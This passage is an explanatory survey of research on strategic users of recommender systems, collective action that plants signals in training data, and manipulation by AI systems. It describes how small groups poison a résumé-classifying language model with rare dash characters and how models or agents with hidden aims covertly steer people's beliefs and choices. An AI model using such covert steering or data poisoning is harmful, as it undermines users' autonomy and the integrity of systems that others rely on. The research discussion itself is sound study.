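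Participants may have done what they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call an *experimenter demand effect*. Telling people that likes count is close to asking for likes. Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time used fewer likes and dislikes than the group given no information, although their instructions mentioned neither. Those who expected recommendations also more often used controls such as pause and rewind, which no instruction mentioned. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, so would have struggled to guess how the researchers expected the two halves to differ.

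This defence works well for the result about expecting recommendations, but less well for the result about likes. If people used likes to get better recommendations, learning that likes count should have mattered most to those who were going to receive recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear difference between this group and the rest. People who expected no recommendations may have been following habits from Spotify or helping the researchers.

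Afterwards, participants said whether they ever try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions, and on average judged that 47 per cent clearly described strategic behaviour and 28 per cent did not. These percentages are rough, because the classifications varied a lot and the question gave examples of such behaviour. One person gave a thumbs-up to a Blink-182 song they hated, hoping to hear more punk. Others used private browsing, or kept several YouTube accounts so that a friend's link wouldn't affect their recommendations. Another deliberately liked things they disliked, to stay unpredictable. The study didn't test whether any of these tactics work.

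### Why unusual tastes may look stronger than they are

Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) surveyed TikTok users for *Recommending to Strategic Users* and found that nearly 60 per cent deliberately try to influence what the app will show them. They then built a model to study which users have most reason to do this. In the model, the app first shows a new user varied content to learn her tastes (the *cold start*), then recommends content based on what she watched.

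Suppose 90 of every 100 users are football fans and 10 are opera fans. Opera fans normally watch 60 per cent of the opera clips they see, and football fans watch 10 per cent. Both groups like pet videos, but football fans watch 80 per cent of them and opera fans 60 per cent. If a new user watches one opera clip and one pet video, the chance that she is an opera fan is only 33 per cent, so the app recommends football. If she skips the pet video, the chance rises to 57 per cent. She could instead watch the pet video and sit through a second opera clip that she finds dull, which would raise the chance to 75 per cent. A football fan doesn't need to do either, because the app recommends football to new users by default.

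Haupt and colleagues prove that minority users exaggerate in this way when the platform assumes everyone is naive. These users watch too much of their own group's content and may avoid mainstream content they would enjoy. This happens even though the platform's goals in their model exactly match its users'. The exaggeration can also hurt other members of the minority. Once most opera fans skip pet videos, an app that refits its model will treat watching a pet video as stronger evidence of liking football. An opera fan who watches a pet video for fun then gets worse recommendations.

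The researchers suggest three remedies. The platform could recommend minority content more often than its best guess would justify, or choose early content that is enjoyable but reveals more about people's tastes. It could also promise to ignore what people do with content that nearly everyone likes. The opera fan in the example could then watch pet videos without being mistaken for a football fan, provided she believed the promise.

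### Creators who respond to the ranking

People who make videos, songs and news articles also depend on these predictions, often for their income. In January 2018, Facebook began to favour posts that it expected to produce "meaningful social interactions", such as comments between friends. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that Facebook staff had warned in internal documents that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage and sensationalism. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent, though other political developments may have contributed.

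Facebook used comments as a proxy for conversations that people value, and creators found that angry posts were an easier way to get comments. This isn't gaming in the sense used so far, because the comments are real and Facebook's model correctly predicted them.

In *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (2023), Jiri Hron and colleagues use a theoretical model in which creators respond both to the ranking and to one another. They show that what creators make depends partly on how much the platform explores by recommending items other than its best guess. If it shows each viewer a nearly random selection, tilted only slightly towards her tastes, a creator gains a little exposure from every viewer by moving closer to that viewer's tastes, so all creators aim at the average viewer. If the platform nearly always shows the best match, a creator can gain more by being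 the best match for a small group. A platform that explores more to learn about unusual tastes can therefore give creators less reason to serve them.

Meena Jagadeesan, Nikhil Garg and Jacob Steinhardt, in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (2022), focus on production costs. Suppose a video with quality *a* for football fans and *b* for opera fans costs $1,000 × (*a*² + *b*²)^(β/2), where β determines how quickly costs rise with quality. A video with quality 1 for just one group costs $1,000. One with quality 1 for both costs $1,414 if β is 1, $2,000 if β is 2 and $4,000 if β is 4. When β is above 2, two separate videos cost less than one that suits both groups, so creators specialise. Specialists face less direct competition, which can let them profit. Neither model requires creators to understand the algorithm in detail, but both assume that creators eventually find the content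 that pays best.

### Planting a signal

A single listener mainly influences her own recommendations. Users generally have to act together to change what a model predicts for other people. The drivers in #DeclineNow acted together by refusing offers, but groups can also change the data a model learns from. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of this.

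In their model, a fraction α of users form a collective. Each member adds an agreed mark, or *signal*, to her data and changes its label to the one the group wants, *y**. The platform then trains its model on a mixture of these altered records and everyone else's. The group's success, *S*(α), is the chance that the model predicts *y** for a randomly chosen record after someone adds the signal to it. If the platform finds the most accurate classifier for its data, then

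*S*(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) × ξ,

where ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal.

The classifier can predict something other than *y** for a marked record only where ordinary records are at least as common as the collective's. Ordinary records with the mark make up (1 − α)ξ of all the data, so they can match or outnumber at most that much of the collective's share, α. The failure rate is therefore at most (1 − α)ξ/α.

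A small group can succeed if its signal is rare enough. Suppose 0.5 per cent of the freelancers on a job site put an unusual dash in their résumés. If one ordinary résumé in 100,000 contains the dash, the group is guaranteed to succeed at least 99.8 per cent of the time. If one in 1,000 does, the guarantee falls to 80 per cent, and if one in 100 does, there is no guarantee.

Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on 29,783 résumés from a freelancing platform. They trained a language model to predict which of ten computing skills each person had, and inserted a rarely used dash after every 20 words in some résumés. When they also changed the skill labels, they could control the model's prediction by altering fewer than 125 of the 25,000 résumés used for training. The spacing of the dashes made little difference. Training the model longer made the collective more successful, because a better-trained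 model picks up rare patterns more reliably.

Real freelancers may be unable to change the labels. In another version, only people who already had the target skill added the dash. About 10 per cent of them, or between 1 and 5 per cent of all résumés depending on the skill, had to take part before the model usually included the target skill among its predictions. It still didn't consistently rank that skill first, because other clues in the résumé indicated different skills. The dash worked much better when the researchers weakened those clues by replacing some labels with random ones.

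Changing a prediction benefits the group only if the platform acts on it. If a listing earns $50 more when the model promotes it, and the group succeeds 90 per cent of the time, members gain $45 on average. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner prove that, in general, the average gain is the group's success rate, *S*(α), times the extra revenue that the prediction brings, as long as the signal itself doesn't put customers off.

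People also need a reason to join. Suppose each member gives up *c* by joining, and people outside the group get a fraction γ of the benefit anyway. Joining is then worthwhile only if the group's success rate, *S*(α), is above *c*/(1 − γ), with full success counted as 1. If *c* is 0.1 and outsiders get 80 per cent of the benefit, the group has to succeed more than half the time. If outsiders get 95 per cent, joining is never worthwhile. People therefore have less reason to join a campaign to promote a singer, which benefits all her fans, than one that uses a secret dash, which is useful only to people who know about it.

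### Fans who add a song to their playlists

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*, found that a model released by the streaming service Deezer gave 80 per cent of its recommendations to 10 per cent of artists. They investigated whether fans could help a new song by adding it to their own playlists. Each simulated fan inserted only that song, at a chosen position.

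The position matters because the model learns which songs tend to follow others. Nearly half the tracks in the data appear in only one playlist. A fan who puts the new song right after one of these gives the model its only example of what follows that track, whereas a new song placed after a hit competes with the songs that follow the hit in thousands of other playlists.

Baumann and Mendler-Dünner trained the Deezer model on 980,000 playlists that Spotify users created between 2010 and 2017, and let a random group of users add the song to their playlists. They measured *amplification*, the share of test playlists for which the model recommended the song divided by the share of training playlists to which the group added it.

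| Share of playlists in the group | After the rarest song in each playlist | At a random position | At the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 22.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1% | 16.4 | 3.4 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 10.7 | 4.3 | 0 |

With about 200 playlists, careful placement got the song recommended for roughly 0.46 per cent of test playlists, while random placement got it no recommendations. Large groups did better with a different tactic, in which members found the most common song in their combined playlists and put the new song just before it. This gave an amplification of about 10 when the group had 2 per cent of all playlists.

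Fans need to know which songs are rare, but the platform doesn't publish its training data. They can use public Spotify play counts as a guide instead. With counts from 2024, a group with 1 per cent of playlists achieved over 85 per cent of the amplification it would have had with full information, even though the playlists were much older than the counts. A group with 0.1 per cent achieved only about half.

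The campaign did little damage to other people's recommendations. Even when the group had more than 3 per cent of playlists, fewer than 15 per cent of the new song's recommendations displaced a relevant song. The losses were spread across songs of all levels of popularity. However, a record label that controls many playlists or a star with millions of fans could use the same method. The simulated fans were also a random sample of users, whereas real fans of one singer probably have similar playlists, and so would have fewer different places to put her song.

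### When groups get in each other's way

A platform with many users may face several campaigns at once. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé experiment with two groups. When acting alone, each group could get the model to classify nearly all its marked résumés as it wanted. When both acted, success could fall to about 25 per cent, even though the groups marked their résumés with different characters and wanted different job categories. The model's tokenizer, which breaks text into units, had converted both characters into the same unit.

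Neither character appeared in the original résumés, so both were good choices under the theory for a single group. When the groups used characters that appeared in a few ordinary résumés, they didn't interfere with each other, and at low levels of participation they helped each other. A group that chooses the rarest possible signal therefore risks choosing one that the model can't distinguish from another group's.

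Karan and colleagues also simulated groups of 10 to 50 people who changed their film ratings. Two groups helped each other when both were promoting films or both were trying to push films down the rankings. A group promoting some films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even when the researchers chose people with tastes as different as possible. A group's size mattered much more than how similar its members were.

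Later theory describes these conflicts more generally. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2025), success depends on the size of each group, how rare its signal is, and how closely the groups' targets agree. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) adds a way for a group to estimate from its members' unaltered data how strongly people who belong to no group will counteract its signal. In *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025), the guaranteed success rate also depends on how the platform adapts to its users' data.

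Some groups might act on behalf of others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) models a recommender that explores little and learns only the strongest patterns in its ratings. The recommender serves the majority well but gives minority users popular items they don't like. If enough majority users give high ratings to the minority's favourites, the system learns those tastes too. The paper identifies conditions under which this helps the minority without making anyone's recommendations worse. But majority users have little to gain, so a campaign would need people willing to make the effort for strangers.

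The experiments with résumés, playlists and film ratings all used stored data and simulated members, and the platform trained on whatever it received. A real job site could remove odd characters before training, and 125 résumés with the same strange dash might attract attention. A playlist with one extra song looks much more ordinary. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner leave the platform's defences to future research, so their results show what fans could achieve against a service that isn't trying to stop them.

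### What a like records

When users are strategic, a like reflects what they believe about the algorithm as well as whether they enjoyed the song. Suppose likes rise by 20 per cent when a music service tries out a new algorithm. Cen and colleagues point out that users may be pressing the button more often to correct recommendations they enjoy less, though the service would normally conclude that they prefer the new ones. Even a small change in how an app describes itself could affect its data, as one sentence about likes did in the music-player experiment.

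More powerful models don't necessarily solve this problem. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Madry, 2023) shows that a wider choice of models, which would normally help a platform, can leave it worse off when users are strategic. It proposes that platforms aim for algorithms that give users no reason to be strategic and guarantee them some minimum benefit. A platform could move towards this by letting users choose between several algorithms or say directly what they want to see more or less of. If the listener could tell her app to forget the nursery rhymes, she wouldn't need to skip them, and the songs she played would be better evidence of what she enjoys.

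A platform could also measure the problem by explaining to a random group of users how it uses likes, leaving their recommendations unchanged at first, and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. If the explanation alone changes how often people click like, the platform shouldn't treat the number of likes as a direct measure of enjoyment.

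## From prediction to manipulation

A music app that can predict how a listener will respond to each song can play the one she will enjoy most, or the one most likely to stop her from closing the app before the next advert. She can't easily tell which it is doing, because she just hears a song either way. Choosing a song to keep her in the app may be manipulation, depending on how the song affects her decision to stay and on how manipulation is defined.

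### What counts as manipulation

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence. A manipulator intentionally and covertly affects someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how she decides. The influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily discover it by examining her own reasons. The weaknesses may be common to most people, such as a tendency to follow the crowd, or personal, such as a fear of losing her job.

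Unlike manipulation, persuasion offers a person reasons that she can weigh for herself. Coercion leaves her only one reasonable option, but she usually knows that somebody is forcing her. Susser and colleagues treat deception as one kind of manipulation. For example, someone who wants his partner to clean the house might falsely say that his mother is coming to visit. People can also manipulate with true statements, as when someone mentions recent plane crashes to keep a friend from boarding a flight.

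Setting a price differs from all of these because it changes the deal without interfering with the buyer's judgement. The woman who would pay up to $100 for headphones may resent a price of $99, but she can still compare it with what they are worth to her. If she can't buy them elsewhere, the price works just as well when she knows how the shop set it. A false tag saying "was $150" works only while she believes it.

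These definitions assume a human manipulator, but a model may learn to influence people in ways its designers did not intend. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) identifies four features that a definition for such cases might include. The table applies them to two hard cases: a discount timed to a moment of weakness and a recommender that narrows a listener's tastes.

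| Feature | Meaning | Timed discount | Narrower tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people improves the system's score in training | Yes, if its score depends on sales | Yes, if narrow tastes keep people listening |
| Intent | The system behaves as if it had planned the influence | Clear if it looks for anxious customers | Usually unclear |
| Covertness | People don't know how the system is trying to change them | She sees the offer but not why it came then | She hears the songs but may not notice the trend |
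| Harm | People end up worse off | Depends on what she would have bought anyway | Depends on how her tastes would have changed anyway |

Carroll and colleagues argue that a person who is aware of an influence is being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they don't. This definition of coercion seems too broad. A customer who knows that her $99 price was set for her personally, objects to it and pays anyway would count as coerced, although the shop hasn't taken away any of her options.

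Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025, bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative techniques or exploit people's age, disability or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), written before lawmakers adopted the final text, links the word "purposefully" to intent, which distinguishes systematic manipulation from an accident. It also warns that covertness is usually a good proxy for manipulation but sometimes misleading.

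### A discount at one in the morning

Suppose a shopping app infers from a woman's browsing and a declined card payment that she is anxious. At 1 a.m. it offers her a $200 coat for $160, for the next ten minutes. Everything in the message is true, and the price is lower than before. But the app timed the offer for when she is less likely to think the purchase over, and she has no way of knowing that. By Susser and colleagues' definition, this timing is manipulative, even though the discount isn't.

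The case is less clear if the app never looked for anxiety. A model might learn only that offers sell well at 1 a.m. after a declined payment, without anyone at the company asking why. Carroll and colleagues mention a philosophical view that someone can be manipulative just by pursuing an aim and being reckless about how they achieve it. On that view, a company that sends whichever offers sell best and never checks who is buying might be manipulative.

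Harm is also uncertain. If she would have bought the coat anyway, she saves $40. If she wouldn't have and regrets buying it, she may be $160 poorer. The company could test for harm, though an outsider couldn't, by sending the offer at random times and comparing how many coats customers return.

Companies may already be able to find such moments. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 newspaper report on internal Facebook documents that described detecting when teenagers felt stressed, anxious or useless. Facebook said it had never used this information to target advertisements, but did not deny that it could do so. Susser and colleagues also imagine banks advertising high-interest loans to people desperate for money. Such a loan is more likely than a coat to cause the significant harm that Article 5 requires.

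### A recommender that narrows tastes

Suppose a listener spends 40 per cent of her listening time on jazz and the rest on folk and opera. The app is best at recommending jazz, so it plays more of it. A year later, jazz takes up 80 per cent of that time. She chose to listen to each song, and nobody at the company wanted her to give up opera.

Measuring how much the app changed her listening requires an estimate of what she would have listened to without it. If similar people without the app went from 40 to 60 per cent jazz, the app accounts for only half of her change. But Carroll and colleagues point out that "without the app" could mean random recommendations, a competitor's recommendations or no platform at all, and each could give a different answer. A change in taste also isn't necessarily harmful, since she may enjoy music more than before.

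To reduce the guesswork, Carroll and colleagues suggest that a platform could find out in advance how much time people want to spend on it, and ask afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed. If a listener says in January that she wants to keep exploring opera, the app has a standard to meet. Her approval in December is weaker evidence, because her changed tastes may have affected what she approves of.

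### How prediction could lead to manipulation

According to one argument, better prediction brings more manipulation because it helps firms search for the message most likely to work on each person. Suppose a shop could send a customer any of 1,000 messages, and on average 5 per cent of messages lead to a sale. If it can predict her response to each one, it can send the message with the best chance, perhaps 12 per cent, without knowing why that message works. The more accurate its predictions, the more effective this search is. If the shop also profits from the result, and the customer can't notice or resist what it is doing, it will manipulate her more as its predictions improve.

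The first difficulty is that the shop needs to predict how a customer would respond to different messages. A lender may know that an applicant has a 6 per cent chance of default without knowing which words would persuade her to borrow more. To find out, a company generally has to vary its messages and compare the responses. Large platforms can do this easily, but many other organisations that predict people's choices can't.

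A search also finds the model's mistakes. Suppose all 1,000 messages really have a 5 per cent chance of success, and the model's estimates are typically off by about one percentage point. The highest estimate will then be around 8 per cent, but that message will still work only 5 per cent of the time. The more messages the shop considers, the more it depends on the model being right about unusual ones.

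### Steering people's choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) showed that this kind of search can work on real people. In the simplest task, a participant repeatedly chose between a square on the left and one on the right, then saw a smiley face if the choice had earned a reward and a sad face if it hadn't. Before each choice, a program decided which squares would earn a reward. Its goal was to make the participant prefer one square, the target, but it had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole task.

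The researchers first trained a neural network to imitate people, using the choices of 484 participants in an ordinary version of the task. They then trained the program by trial and error against this imitation, giving it a point each time the imitation chose the target. The program could practise far more often this way than it could have with human players.

Finally, 157 new people played against the program online. They chose the target 70 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent that might be expected from equal numbers of rewards. In simulations, the program tended to place the target's rewards on rounds when the player would choose it. It put the other square's rewards on rounds when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so the player never saw many of them.

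The method also steered people in a test of response inhibition and in a social exchange game. For the game, Dezfouli and colleagues built one version of the program to produce a fair outcome, so the technique doesn't have to work against the person it steers.

The task made steering easier than it would be in ordinary life. Participants had no reason to prefer either square and learned about them only from the program, whereas a shopper has tastes, past experience and friends to ask. The 70 per cent figure measures control more than harm, because a participant who always chose the same square would have earned 25 rewards with either one.

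The program did better against the imitation, which chose the target 76.4 per cent of the time. One possible reason is that the program partly exploited errors in the imitation. Dezfouli and colleagues suggest another, that the people in the original data differed from those in the final test.

Like Centaur, the program relied on what each participant had chosen and seen so far, and it used no information about anyone's age, politics or personality. Rules that limit the collection of personal facts may therefore do little to stop a system from steering people who use it repeatedly, because it can learn from their responses.

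### Conversations with a hidden aim

A chatbot has far more ways to influence someone than a program that hands out smiley faces. Carroll and colleagues cite a study by Bai that found language models could write political messages as persuasive as those written by people. But a persuasive message isn't necessarily manipulative, since it may give readers good reasons they can check.

Hidden aims are closer to what Susser and colleagues describe. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes research by Shen and colleagues in which people asked AI agents pursuing hidden incentives for everyday advice. The agents measurably changed what people believed in the short term. The 2026 paper adapts this set-up to test whether an interface that discloses manipulation can counteract it, again measuring changes in belief.

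Changes in belief are easier to measure than harm, and a short experiment is less likely to do lasting damage. But an agent could change someone's mind because it writes well, the person trusts it, or it has predicted which argument will work on them. To separate these explanations, researchers have to compare an agent that adapts to each person with an equally fluent one that doesn't. A short-term effect also doesn't show whether the person would still hold the new belief a month later, or act on it.

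### Noticing and resisting

Susser and colleagues argue that an influence affects a person much less once she knows about it, because she can take it into account. A woman who knows that the app sends discounts when she is anxious can wait until morning before buying. But the knowledge has to be fairly specific to help. In the lottery experiment on personalised pricing, people who knew that a model would use their film ratings still couldn't work out which answers would lower the price.

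Researchers also have trouble finding out what people noticed. Participants may be wrong about how a system works, and asking whether it tried to influence them may prompt them to say yes. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead, but even the designers of a complex model may not know what strategy it has learned.

Regulators face a similar problem. If a company shows each customer different messages at different times, it may be unable to reconstruct what a particular person saw. Carroll and colleagues report the legal scholar Willis's concern that courts often ask how a reasonable person would react to an advert, which works poorly as a test when the company aimed the advert at one person at a particular moment.

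Klenk and Hancock (2019) object to a different step in Susser and colleagues' argument. They say the claim that manipulative technology makes people less autonomous needs empirical testing. A listener might not know why the app chose a song and still be able to stop listening whenever she likes. People can also give up control to a system with no predictive skill, like the participants who left a dollar behind because they thought an AI had predicted their choice.

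### Whether accuracy rewards steering

A company that earns money from sales has an obvious reason to steer its customers, but it is less clear whether a model trained only to make accurate predictions would learn to steer people.

Carroll and colleagues analyse such incentives with *causal influence diagrams*, which show how a system's decisions affect the world and how those effects change the system's score. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path in the diagram runs from its decisions through that thing to its score. Suppose a music app's score is a listener's total listening time over a year. Today's songs affect her tastes, and her tastes affect how long she listens in June, so the app has an incentive to influence her tastes. If the score depended only on whether she finishes the current song, changing her later tastes would not raise it.

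Short-term scores can still lead systems to promote clickbait or posts that make people angry. Carroll and colleagues note that many platforms seem to be considering a switch to long-term measures, originally in part to reduce clickbait. The switch would remove one problem but allow slower manipulation, which would be harder to detect.

When engineers train a model on stored records, its predictions don't change the records, so it appears to have no such opportunity. But the engineers also choose which models to keep. Suppose they have two models that predict whether listeners will finish a song.

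| | Correct on last month's records | Correct after a month of use |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 72% | 72% |
| Model B | 70% | 76% |

Model B improves because its recommendations narrow people's tastes, which makes their choices easier to predict. Engineers will keep A if they compare the models on old records, but B if they compare them in use. If they compare models in use every month, they will gradually select ones that narrow tastes, though neither they nor the training process had that aim. Computer scientists call a change in the data that a system itself causes *auto-induced distribution shift*. Carroll and colleagues think that repeated retraining and tuning might favour manipulative strategies in this way, even when each model is trained only on short-term measures.

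A more capable system might not need this outside selection. If it compares several possible forecasts and picks the one with the best expected score, this rule favors forecasts that make the outcome easier to predict, as it did for the optimal model in the example with renters and owners. But a model that only fits patterns in old records doesn't evaluate the consequences of its forecasts, so it can't choose among them on that basis. The disagreement is about which kind of system training will produce. Accuracy on stored records can't settle it, because the outcomes in those records are fixed and both kinds of system would score best by matching them.

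An incentive to influence people doesn't guarantee that a system will do so either. It may have too little data to learn how, or may learn a simpler strategy that works well enough. Engineers can also try to remove the incentive, for instance by penalising influence, or hide it by training the system as though its recommendations had no effect on tastes. But some systems are useful only because they influence people. An AI maths tutor, for example, is supposed to change what a student believes about algebra through the exercises it chooses.

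### Measuring the power to steer

A company with every reason to steer people may still be unable to move them very far. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how far it can. Let *U* be a group of people and *F* the set of changes that the company could make to its algorithm. Person *u* has data *z*(*u*) now and would have data *z_f*(*u*) after change *f*. The company's *performative power* is

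P = max over *f* in *F* of (1/|*U*|) Σ E[ dist(*z*(*u*), *z_f*(*u*)) ],

where the sum runs over everyone in *U*, |*U*| is the number of people, E is an average over chance, and dist is a chosen measure of distance. (Strictly, P is a supremum, since there may be no single largest change.)

Suppose three people watch 10, 20 and 30 minutes of political videos a day. After a change to the ranking, they would watch 16, 20 and 24 minutes. The total stays the same, but individual viewing times change by 6, 0 and 6 minutes, an average of 4. If no other available change would have a larger effect, the company's performative power over their viewing is 4 minutes a day. An investigator who studied other people, other changes or another kind of behaviour would get a different number, so the figure is useful only if those choices are stated.

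Performative power limits what a company can gain by steering people. Hardt and colleagues proved that a company that ignores its own influence and fits a model to existing data has a performative risk at most 4*L*P above the lowest possible. As before, *L* limits how much the loss can change when the data move by one unit. A company with no performative power can therefore do no better than learn from people as they are. Hardt and colleagues compare such a company to a firm that has to accept the market price.

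The earlier lending example shows how an applicant's alternatives limit this power. If approval is worth $200 to her and each additional point on her credit score costs her $4, the lender can induce her to raise her score by up to 50 points. If she could get a loan elsewhere that is worth $120 to her, the first lender's approval is worth only $80 more, so she will raise her score by at most 20 points.

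Personalisation increases the lender's power. With a single threshold of 600, only people between 550 and 600 change their scores. A lender that could set a separate threshold for each person, 50 points above their current score, could make everybody raise their score by 50 points.

Competition can remove a lender's performative power. Suppose two identical lenders both use the lowest threshold at which they don't lose money, and applicants always choose the lender that is better for them. If one lender raises its threshold, its applicants go to the other and their scores stay the same. If it lowers its threshold, it loses money. Hardt and colleagues proved that each lender's performative power is then zero.

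Zero power means only that neither lender can change applicants' behaviour by acting alone. Applicants may still be paying to reach the threshold both lenders use, and the lenders could regain a monopoly's power by colluding. The result also depends on applicants recognising the better offer. A manipulative lender would try to interfere with that judgement, so competition may protect applicants less from manipulation than from strict thresholds.

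### Moving a search result down one place

In 2017 the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping comparison service in search results. Google had moved rival services down the page and displayed its own in prominent boxes. The European Union's highest court upheld the decision in 2024.

In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how much such changes affect what people click. They built a browser extension that rearranged search pages before the user saw them, with a delay of about 40 milliseconds. For each search, it chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. Over five months, 85 volunteers made 56,971 clicks, of which the researchers analysed 45,625. Nearly 99 per cent were on Google.

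Google's top result normally received 43 per cent of clicks. When the extension moved it down one place, its share fell to 24 per cent. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half.

The researchers also estimated the combined effect of a lower position and the boxes and advertisements. On searches for which Google normally shows a shopping box, the top result got 66 per cent fewer clicks than it did on a page that left it in first place and had no boxes or advertisements. This estimate is less certain because such searches made up only 3.2 per cent of the data, or roughly 1,500 clicks spread over several versions of the page.

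Google's power over a rival website also depends on how much of the site's traffic comes through Google. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give a hypothetical example in which 80 per cent of a site's search visitors come from Google, and 70 per cent of those arrive when the site is among the top two results. They reduce the 66 per cent effect by a fifth to allow for the smaller effect in second place. In this example, Google could influence about 30 per cent of the site's search traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66).

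The volunteers may not be typical, because the researchers had contacted them personally. Each search got a random arrangement, so the experiment shows how people react to an occasional change but not what they would do if Google's results became permanently worse. Some evidence suggests they would notice. An earlier experiment on Bing, part of the Commission's investigation, had to stop after a week because users were sensitive to the drop in quality.

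People may click on the first result because they trust the ranking, so a large effect of position doesn't show that Google manipulates anyone. The experiment suggests that this trust has some basis, because Google's own top choice got more clicks when it was listed first than other results did when the extension put them there. But whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so a search engine that put its own service at the top could benefit from the same trust.
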